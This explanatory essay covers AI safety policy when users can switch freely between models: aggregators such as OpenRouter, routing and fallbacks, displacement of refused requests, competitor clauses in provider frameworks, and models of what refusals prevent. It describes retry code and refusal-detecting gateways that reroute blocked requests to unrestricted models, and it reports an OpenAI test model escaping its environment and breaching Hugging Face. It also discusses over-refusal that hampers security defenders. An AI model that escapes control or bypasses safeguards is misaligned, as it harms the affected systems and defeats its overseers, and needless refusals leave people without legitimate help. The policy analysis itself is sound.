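# Safety policy when users can switch freely between competing AI models

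## How people reach AI models and who controls what

On a chat service that offers models from many companies, a user can take a request that one model declines to another model. For example, a security tester might ask for code that exploits a known flaw in an old web server. If the first model declines, the tester can pick a different company's model from a menu in the same window, send the message again and possibly get the code. On OpenRouter, a large service of this kind, prepaid credits work with every model, so neither the tester nor someone planning a break-in would need a new account or payment to try again.

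Providers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop AI models and set the rules for their use. A restriction is any rule or mechanism a provider uses to stop its model from giving certain answers or serving certain users. The restriction users notice most is the refusal, in which the model declines a request. A provider can restrict only its own models, and users can often switch to a competitor's model within seconds. Whether a restriction still does any good depends on who is asking, how much the other models differ and how hard it is to switch. It also depends on the companies between provider and user, some of which can change a model's instructions or replace one model with another without the user noticing.

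### The routes to a model

The most familiar way to reach an AI model is through the provider's own app, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The provider runs the model, designs the interface and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Users usually don't see these instructions. The provider also knows who holds the account and can review that person's earlier conversations.

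Software developers mostly use the provider's programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send text to the model and receive replies. With an API, the customer writes the system prompt, while the provider still runs the model and the checks around it. The customer is typically a business, and the people typing may be thousands of users the provider doesn't know.

Many of those businesses make wrappers, which are apps with their own interface and system prompt on top of another company's model. A homework helper, an airline's service chat and a companion app can run on the same model and still behave quite differently. AI labs call the company behind a wrapper the operator, a term that also appears in some laws.

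An aggregator offers many providers' models through one account or interface. Individuals can use it as a chat page, and wrappers can use it as a single programming interface to all those models. The computing usually happens elsewhere, at a host, which is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, whether or not it developed the model. For instance, Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from Anthropic and OpenAI on its Bedrock service. Operators, aggregators and hosts are all intermediaries, and one request can pass through all three.

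The last route is for users to run a model themselves, with no company in between. Some providers publish a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone with strong enough hardware can download such an open-weight model and run it at home. Hosts can also download it and sell access on their own terms.

### Where restrictions sit

Some restrictions are part of the model itself. A provider trains the model to decline certain requests, and because that tendency is in the weights, it applies in every wrapper and on every host. It is least secure in an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can train them further until the refusals mostly disappear.

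Filters are separate programs that read requests or replies and can block them. They cover only traffic through the computers they run on, so a downloaded model has no filters unless its new owner adds them. Anthropic runs filters across its Claude products and acknowledges in its help pages that they sometimes block legitimate work. The company is considering ways to open up access for people doing defensive cybersecurity and biology research, like the tester in the opening example.

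The system prompt is a weaker layer of control, held by whoever writes it. An operator can use it to restrict a model to chemistry homework, or to tell the model to be franker than it would be in the provider's own app, within the limits set by training and filters.

Account rules cover who may sign up, how old they must be and what gets them suspended. These rules work best when the provider can recognise the same person or company over time. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries" for ChatGPT, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them when a later conversation looks harmless on its own. If the user has that later conversation in another company's app, that company won't have the notes.

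This reliance on memory is also why providers and their business customers argue about logs. A single request for a fragment of attack code may look innocent, and the misuse may become apparent only across fifty such requests. Anthropic therefore required 30 days of data retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions while preserving its promise of zero data retention. OpenAI requires customers who use the system to set up storage under their own control, according to its documentation.

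### OpenRouter, the main aggregator

OpenRouter started in early 2023 on the assumption that no single model would be best at everything. Its customers can change models without rewriting their code or renegotiating contracts, according to *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Orrick. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) explained that OpenRouter charges a percentage on top of the model's own price. It therefore earns something whichever model a customer chooses, and it loses little when a refusal sends the customer to another model on OpenRouter.

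In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models process text and providers bill for it.) OpenRouter said in the announcement that it offered more than 400 models, though its home page has listed more than 500, from over 80 hosts.

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, about 29 times the 7.18 trillion of a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of the 210 trillion. Yicai Global cautions that these figures are not market shares, because they leave out the providers' own interfaces, the big cloud platforms and all consumer apps. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use the models, since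 a single automated coding agent can process more text than a great many people chatting.

On 19 August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for an undisclosed price. Press estimates ranged from just over $7 billion (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*) to $8 billion (Albergotti, 2026, *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*). Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion earlier in the year. OpenRouter expected the sale to close "in the coming weeks", but by early December neither company appears to have announced that it had closed.

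OpenRouter promised that its product and its neutrality between models would not change. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* says the purchase gives Stripe "a strategic control point", and notes that the expense-management company Ramp launched a rival product on the day of the deal.

### One request, from wrapper to host and back

Suppose a student uses a study app whose operator has chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through OpenRouter. OpenRouter lists Anthropic, Google and Amazon as hosts for that model.

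1. The student types a question. The app adds its system prompt and the earlier part of the conversation, then sends the bundle to OpenRouter with the operator's key, a code that shows whom to bill. The student's name and email address normally stay with the app.
2. OpenRouter checks the key and screens the text for child sexual abuse material, a step that OpenRouter planned to apply to all requests from 27 October 2026. It drops any host whose data policy the operator has ruled out. Its router, the software that decides which model or host answers a request, then picks one of the rest, say Amazon's Bedrock.
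3. AWS may run its own automated abuse checks. The model produces an answer or a refusal.
4. If Bedrock is down or overloaded, OpenRouter automatically tries another host for the same model. If all of them fail, it can move on to a different model, provided the operator has listed one.
5. The reply comes back labelled with the model that wrote it. OpenRouter records token counts and timings and charges the operator. The app may trim or check the text before the student sees it, and the operator decides whether to display the model's name.

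Step 4 can reproduce the opening example without any human choice at the moment of refusal. OpenRouter's developer guide, *Model Fallbacks*, includes moderation flags as well as technical faults among the errors that send a request to the next model. Its sample code puts a Claude Sonnet model first and MythoMax, a small open-weight model, second. OpenRouter leaves this feature off by default because it changes which model answers. The fallback would probably not start when a model declines in ordinary prose, because the aggregator receives what looks like a successful reply. To get around such refusals, an operator would have to write code that detects them and retries with another model, which is not hard.

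Responsibility for spotting abuse weakens along the chain. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the AWS account and can suspend access if nobody answers. That account is presumably OpenRouter's, two steps away from the student, unless the operator has connected its own AWS key. For the more powerful Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some large customers until the end of 2026, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS does not share the retained text with the model's provider, so Anthropic could have no record of a dangerous question that its own model answered.

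Hosts also differ in what they store. According to OpenRouter, Google has reserved the right since 18 October 2026 to keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days if they were sent to its own models on its Vertex cloud service. OpenRouter lets customers exclude hosts with such terms. When several hosts offer the same model, a customer can sometimes keep using it and choose the host that stores the least data.

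The table sets out what each party is technically able to do. Contracts forbid some of it.

| Party | Change the system prompt | Choose the model | Filter text | Identify the user | Keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, in its own app | Yes | Yes, even against the user's choice | Yes | Yes, through the account | Yes |
| Provider, through its own API | The customer writes it | The customer picks from the provider's list | Yes | Usually only the business customer | Yes, unless it has agreed to zero retention |
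| Provider, when another company hosts its model | No | No | Only what training has built in, plus any filters the host agrees to run | No | Not on Bedrock, where AWS holds the retained text |
| Wrapper's operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the app requires an account | Yes |
| Aggregator | Yes, since the whole request passes through it | Picks the host; picks the model if the customer allows it | Yes | Usually only the paying customer | OpenRouter always keeps metadata, and text in limited cases |
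| Host | Yes, since it receives the whole request | Could substitute another model | Yes | Only the account that pays | Depends on the host and the model |
| User of a wrapper | Rarely | Only if the app has a menu | No | n/a | Own copy only |
| Person running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes, or can remove filters | n/a | Yes |

OpenRouter, the aggregator, stores prompts and replies if the customer opts in, and it gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use the text to improve its product. It also keeps text that its screening flags as possible child abuse material, and for certain hosts it may retain text to prevent abuse. Otherwise it keeps only metadata, such as the length of the request and the time it took, and it does not delete these activity logs when asked. The operator of the study app is thus the only party in the chain that can both read the whole conversation and connect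 it to a particular student. A dishonest intermediary further along could still copy the text in transit.

### When the provider switches the model

Providers also move users between models inside their own apps. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. It would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected", wording that Reece (2025), a software developer, quoted with approval.

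By the end of the month, OpenAI was responding to complaints from users who had chosen the older GPT-4o model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. That October, OpenAI wrote in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it would instead send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting.

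Anthropic also switches models automatically across the Claude products, alongside the classifiers that block requests. For a provider, switching has an advantage over a flat refusal because the user still gets some answer and has less reason to leave. It works only while the provider controls the choice of model. For example, an operator who calls one named model through an aggregator does not get ChatGPT's routing.

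### What a switch costs the user

Economists call whatever a customer loses by changing supplier a switching cost. For a user of AI models there are several:

- Price: a second subscription, or payment by the token.
- A new account, with an email address, a payment card and perhaps an age check.
- Lost history: old conversations, uploaded files and whatever the first app had learned about the user's preferences.
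- A weaker model, if the one that will answer is less capable than the one that refused.

Businesses that switch models also have to change code and contracts and retest system prompts they had tuned to the old model. Running an open-weight model at home requires hardware and some skill.

Most of these switching costs have fallen. Users of an aggregator pay for many models from a single balance, so they don't need a second account or subscription. OpenRouter accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer whose program already calls OpenAI can reach hundreds of other models with small changes. People can use open-weight models without buying hardware because hosts rent out access to them. Some providers now offer tools that import chat history or saved preferences from a competitor's app, which gives regular users less reason to stay where they are. People who already use several services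 in the same period, which economists call multi-homing, have incurred most of these costs before a model refuses a request.

Users who switch may still get a weaker model, because import tools and shared balances don't make the second model better at the task. That gap narrows only as competing providers improve their models, and it matters more for some requests than others. Many models can explain a common medicine's side effects, but few may be able to find an unknown flaw in well-tested software. Losing conversation history also matters more to some users than others. The tester with a one-off request for exploit code loses none by switching, while someone who has confided in a companion app for a year leaves most of it behind.

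## The case that one provider's restrictions only move users elsewhere

A provider can train its model to refuse a request, but it has far less control over whether the user gets the answer from another source. Some security researchers, and to a degree the providers themselves, argue that when many capable models are available, a refusal mostly changes which company supplies the answer. Their argument mainly concerns misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, because a person with a plan has a reason to try another model.

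On this view, a restriction's effect depends on displacement, the share of blocked requests that users successfully complete with another model. If a restriction blocks 1,000 harmful requests and displacement is 95%, it prevents 50 of them from succeeding. With 100% displacement it prevents none, even if it never fails on the provider's own model.

### What has to be true

To move elsewhere, a user needs another model that can do the task and won't refuse it. One such model is enough, even if ten other providers refuse. Open-weight models make it hard to eliminate every alternative, because people can share copies that no longer refuse. The alternative also doesn't have to be the best model on the market. Many models write well enough to produce a convincing phishing email.

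For harder tasks, there may not yet be another model that users can switch to, but supporters of the argument expect that there soon will be. In an action plan on cybersecurity, OpenAI predicts that the most advanced cyber capabilities will not stay limited to a few leading American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. If so, a restriction on a new capability works at first but loses its effect as other developers catch up, unless they restrict it too.

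A user who switches manually also has to know about the substitute. An aggregator's menu lists the alternatives next to the model that refused, and one person who finds a lenient model can tell a whole forum. In a wrapper with automatic fallback, the operator has chosen the second model in advance, so the user doesn't need to know it exists.

Finally, the answer has to be worth more to the user than the time and money it takes to switch. For a one-off request through an aggregator, switching takes a few seconds and perhaps a few cents. Someone who expects to extort a large sum from a hospital would accept far more trouble and expense, including renting computers to run an open-weight model.

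If 90% of blocked users have a working substitute, 90% of those know about it and 90% of those switch, displacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The restriction would still stop more than a quarter of the blocked use. The claim that a restriction does nothing therefore requires each share to be very close to 100%. Supporters of that claim can reply that the average hardly matters, because the shares are highest among the people most likely to do harm.

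### Attackers choose their model, defenders often can't

Suppose a filter blocks 100 people who ask for attack code. Ten of them plan a break-in, and the other 90 are security testers, analysts and students. Nine of the attackers switch to another model, but only 45 of the others do. The filter has then stopped one attacker and 45 people with legitimate work. The overall displacement rate of 54% makes the filter look fairly useful only because it combines the two groups.

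The figures are invented, but there is a reason to expect the pattern. An attacker can use any model that works, while a company's security staff usually have to use tools their employer has approved, under contracts that govern where sensitive data may go. If the approved model refuses, they can't simply paste a client's files into an unapproved one.

Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, made this argument in a 2026 article. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the time security teams lose when a model mistakes their work for an attack. For example, a model may refuse to unscramble a piece of malware's disguised code or to explain how a working exploit does its damage. The analyst then has to do the job by hand, possibly in the middle of an incident. Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse them. It names GLM-5.2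 and Kimi K3 as readily available models with far fewer restrictions than the leading Western services. It adds that attackers can strip the refusals from other models but mostly don't have to.

The article's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and compromised the platform's systems. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. When Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to help with the forensic investigation, it refused. They lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Cisco Talos points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

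This incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders and that a less restricted model can do the refused work. It doesn't show how attackers choose models, because the attacker was an AI system that OpenAI itself was testing. On that question, Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored groups that providers had banned moved to models on their own computers, but it names no group or case and gives no refusal rates. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how security teams set up their AI tools.

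### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Cisco Talos singles out Anthropic's Fable as a model with stronger cyber capabilities and correspondingly tighter guardrails. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It also required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention.

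The rerouting affects users unequally even when the filter makes no mistakes. It makes little difference to someone whose question the weaker model can handle. But for someone who needs Fable 5's full hacking ability, whether to break into a system or to defend one, it works much like a refusal. That person can get around it only if another model is nearly as good as Fable 5 at the task.

Cisco Talos argues that the best closed models were far enough ahead a few months earlier for defenders to accept the friction, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. Its article gives no test results for this, and the best open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by some months. Reading a suspicious script probably doesn't require those months of progress, but finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software might, so Fable 5's safeguards could still hinder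 an attacker there. The selection argument is therefore more convincing for routine security work than for the rare abilities that worry providers most.

Anthropic partly answers the defenders' complaint. It exempts some trusted users from its chemical and biological weapons filters, and it is considering wider access for defensive cybersecurity. This helps only defenders Anthropic has vetted, and a team in the middle of an incident may not have time to apply.

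Cisco Talos recommends that security teams stop depending on one provider's permission. They could run a model themselves or rent computing from a company that adds no refusals of its own. They could also set up a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to an unrestricted model. Its most speculative proposal is that a whole industry pay for a shared model governed by its members. If many defenders took this advice, the safety penalty would shrink. The original restriction would also have less effect, since neither attackers nor defenders would depend on the model that refuses.

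### How the argument entered safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, several providers have accepted part of this reasoning for their most dangerous capabilities. These documents describe which capabilities could lead to mass harm and what protections they call for. The reasoning concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, here the models competitors already offer.

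Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces how the policy's competitor clause broadened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, whose wording still applied in 2025, required only that another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

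OpenAI added a section on marginal risk in April 2025. Anthropic replaced its own clause in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy took effect. The table compares the terms.

| | Anthropic's clause in 2025 | OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this | Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk industry-wide, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk |
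| What the company may do | Lower its own protections | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability | Continue development or deployment |
| What it must do in return | Put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk | Judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm; announce the change; stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this | Publish how competitors compare, how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects and what it did to promote regulation; get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |
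| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | In force, though OpenAI is rewriting the framework | In force since 8 July 2026 |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and a Critical one opens a new route. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival lab had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical capabilities, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI meet the conditions in the table.

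OpenAI's first condition turns the displacement argument into a test. If anyone can already get the same help from a less protected model, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards should add little to the total risk. If most people can't, OpenAI fails the test and has to keep its safeguards. Under the third condition, OpenAI promises to keep an extra layer of protection on its model to avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety". This goes further than the argument requires, because the extra layer would prevent no harm if every user OpenAI refused got the same help elsewhere.

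The argument fits one part of the trigger badly. The clause applies when another company has developed a dangerous model, even if it hasn't released it, and users can't switch to an unreleased model. Such a model can still cause harm if someone steals it or if it acts on its own, as happened at Hugging Face, but those dangers don't depend on where users go after a refusal.

OpenAI also takes competitors into account in a less visible way. For each covered release, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The requirement to make a public announcement is in the marginal-risk section, so the committee might not have to announce anything if it gave a rival's model some weight in an ordinary decision.

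OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, appears stricter. Under its rules on accepting risk, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and there is no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI uses both frameworks, so a relaxation under the marginal-risk clause would presumably have to satisfy both.

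Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on competitors' latest models to decide whether a capability is dangerous in the first place. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A moving baseline could hide a large increase in danger, because every release might seem to add almost nothing if each company compared its model only with a rival's from the previous month.

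### What replaced Anthropic's clause

Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Under Version 3, it starts from a lower level and promises to raise it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. It keeps some commitments whatever others do, including its existing filters and access controls against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding measures have become recommendations for the whole industry, and Version 3 drops the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low.

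Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an argument that overlaps with the displacement argument but is not the same. It describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to add protections while others continue without them. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In this account, the danger comes from falling behind other developers. A refused user opening another app is a much smaller event and can happen while the provider remains in the lead.

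An appendix on competitors sets out three situations.

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work if necessary until it has one or loses its lead.
- All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary.
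- A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The displacement argument does not apply in the first two situations. If Anthropic has no comparable competitor, users have no substitute to switch to. If every competitor has strong protections, the substitutes are about as restricted as Anthropic's own model. Anthropic thus promises to hold back in situations where doing so would work even if the displacement argument is correct in all other situations.

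These promises have a high threshold. "Highly capable" means a model could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automated research. Most of today's disputes about refusals fall well below that threshold. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

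The thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in sensitive roles and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The rules on marginal risk would therefore not obviously apply if Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards on Fable 5. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as one of its main areas of risk, so its clause could apply to cyber restrictions.

### Google DeepMind's version

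Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to its own protections, saying in its Frontier Safety Framework that some of them have little social value unless other developers adopt them too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the framework's third version that September, and Google updated the page in April 2026.

The claim that one provider's restrictions only move users elsewhere is easiest to defend for measures that stop thieves from copying a model's weights. If Google guards its weights well and another company leaves an equally capable model exposed, a determined government can steal the exposed one. The claim is harder to defend for protections against a model's mistakes, because a careful answer from Gemini benefits the user regardless of what other companies' models would have written.

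### Whether anyone has used the clauses

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements under the marginal-risk section, it would have to announce the change. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had "not yet arisen".

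Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Williams and Freund describe three choices: keep the promise to pause and act on it, keep it and rely on the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, despite their concern that it makes releases with unacceptable risks more likely. Counting only formal uses of the clauses would miss the rewrite, which affected more of Anthropic's future commitments than a single exception would have.

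OpenAI moved towards more protection in its first case at the Critical level, concluding that its Astra model required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, said that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with nobody directing each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two weeks earlier the company had paused some training and made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing.

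OpenAI announced at the same time that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company doesn't appear to have published the new version yet, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the marginal-risk clause, or on what conditions.

### What the view does not claim

The displacement argument is about how one provider's restriction affects total harm, so it doesn't show that restrictions are pointless when every provider adopts them. Someone who accepts all its premises has a good reason to want common rules, because rules that bind all providers leave users no more lenient provider to switch to. Anthropic draws this conclusion when it recommends that outside bodies oversee all the leading developers.

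The argument also leaves open whether a company may decline to take part in a harm it cannot prevent. A locksmith can refuse to help a man break into his former wife's house while knowing that another locksmith in town will do it. The refusal may not make her any safer, but most people would think the locksmith was entitled to refuse, and many would say he was obliged to. A provider can likewise refuse to write ransomware because it doesn't want to take part in the harm, or because it wants to avoid a lawsuit or keep its staff. But if every user it refuses gets the same help elsewhere, the provider can't claim that refusing prevented an attack.

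## The case that one provider's restrictions still prevent harm

When one model refuses a request, the user doesn't always get the same help elsewhere. Some people give up, some try another model that also refuses, and some get a worse answer. AI models also harm people who never tried to get around a restriction, such as someone who follows bad medical advice. One provider's restrictions may therefore prevent harm even when a competitor offers a similar model with fewer restrictions.

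*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, examined what could go wrong when a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their own risks with those of other companies' models. Under Meta's framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without it, so a second, equally dangerous model might never qualify.

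### What a company has to establish first

According to Williams and colleagues, a company has to establish three things before it can safely lower its safeguards to a competitor's level:

1. The competitor's model has the dangerous capability in question.
2. The competitor's model lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find it hard to measure dangerous capabilities even in their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have little more than press releases and published test results, which may exaggerate the model's abilities or rely on tests that differ from the company's own.

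Safeguards are also hard to compare. A competitor may keep its filters secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders won't see all of them by trying the model. Two companies can reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

A company that overestimates a competitor's model, or underestimates that model's safeguards, will wrongly conclude that its own safeguards prevent little harm. Competitive pressure makes that conclusion tempting. The opposite mistakes are less dangerous because they lead the company to keep safeguards it could have dropped, though its legitimate users then face refusals that protect nobody.

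These problems are smaller for open-weight models, which a competitor can test directly. Companies have also sometimes cooperated on testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But these tests can't measure the effect on total risk, which also depends on who uses each model and what they do after a refusal.

To judge that effect, a company must also decide how large an increase would be "meaningful". If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 2%, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise it by about 22%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

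Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They acknowledge a closer precedent in biology, where people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight, and AI companies mostly do not.

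### When lowering safeguards would leave misuse unchanged

Suppose a terrorist wants a model's help to develop a biological weapon, and a model that will help is already available. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a second company with an equally capable model to lower its safeguards without adding to the danger.

The terrorist must already know about the available model. Someone with little technical knowledge might use the most famous model, even if an obscure one would help more. Lowering the famous model's safeguards would then make an attack more likely to succeed. Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable, partly because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. The condition is more likely to hold for everyday misuse such as phishing, where people can quickly tell whether a model's answer is good.

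Switching must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, though less so for open models unless a host runs them for the user. Habit may also matter, since a person with one popular app on their phone is likely to ask there first.

Finally, using the two models together must give the terrorist no extra help. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold because different models can have complementary strengths.

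### Harm that no user is looking for

Accident risk is the risk that a model harms people who were not seeking harm. A person who receives a confident but dangerous answer about mixing two medicines doesn't know that anything is wrong. If a safeguard makes the model give the correct answer, that person has no reason to look elsewhere for the dangerous one.

Total accident risk therefore grows with the number of people exposed to models with poor safeguards. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each. One has good safeguards, and its model seriously harms one user per million each year. The other has poor safeguards, and its model seriously harms three per million. Together they harm 400 people a year. If the first company lowers its safeguards to its competitor's level, the total rises to 600. The additional 200 people harmed are all users of the first company, whose safeguards had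 protected them even though a worse model was available.

Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and delusions that some people develop during long chatbot conversations. They add that structural risks, which arise when AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow as companies deploy more risky models.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers can't stop, doesn't depend on users choosing a model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model like it would roughly double the probability. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1.99% with two such models (1 − 0.99²) and 9.6% with ten.

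The real total could be higher or lower. Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. But models built in similar ways may share flaws and so tend to fail together, which would make it less likely that at least one fails but more likely that several fail at once. Either way, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another company's equally dangerous one, because the second model brings its own chance of disaster.

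### How much a refusal prevents

For misuse, users' choices do matter, and a short formula can show how much. If a model refuses N harmful requests, the number it prevents is

N × (1 − s·c·q).

Here s is the share of users who try elsewhere, c is the chance that another model complies, and q is how useful its answer is compared with the one the first model would have given. The product s·c·q is displacement adjusted for answer quality, so an answer that is half as useful counts as half a success.

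Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests. Users take 40% of them (400) to another model, which complies with 30% of those (120). Its answers are only 80% as useful, so the 120 count as 96 full successes. The refusals have prevented the equivalent of 904 full successes, even though every user had access to another model.

That result assumes people try only one other model. If they are willing to try five, and each has an independent 30% chance of complying, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or 17%. So c rises to 0.83, and the number prevented falls to 734.

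Determined users are harder to stop. Nearly all of them will try another model, and they will probably work harder to get something useful from it. With s = 0.95, q = 0.9 and the same five alternatives, the refusals prevent only 289 of the 1,000 requests.

All these numbers are invented, and the formula leaves some things out. A user might rephrase the request and get the answer from the original model. Many harmful requests also wouldn't have led to an attack even with a full answer, so preventing 904 of them doesn't mean preventing 904 attacks.

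### Why refusals are not independent

The calculation with five alternatives assumes that each model's decision is independent of the others. In practice, models tend to refuse the same requests, because some requests are plainly more dangerous than others. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) analyzed how several leading models handled sensitive subjects such as biological risks, chemical safety and cybersecurity. All of them refused more often on these subjects than on others, even though the analysis concentrated on scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

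This overlap can greatly change the results. Suppose all five alternatives refuse the same 600 of the 1,000 requests, and each has an independent 75% chance of complying with any of the other 400. Each model still complies with 30% of requests overall, as before, but a user who tries all five succeeds about 40% of the time rather than 83%. The refusals then prevent 872 requests instead of 734 for the less determined users, and 658 instead of 289 for the determined ones.

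In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this kind of overlap by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For refusals, a ratio of 1 would mean that the models refuse independently. In the invented example, all five models refuse the same 60% of requests, compared with an expected 17%, which gives a ratio of about 3.6.

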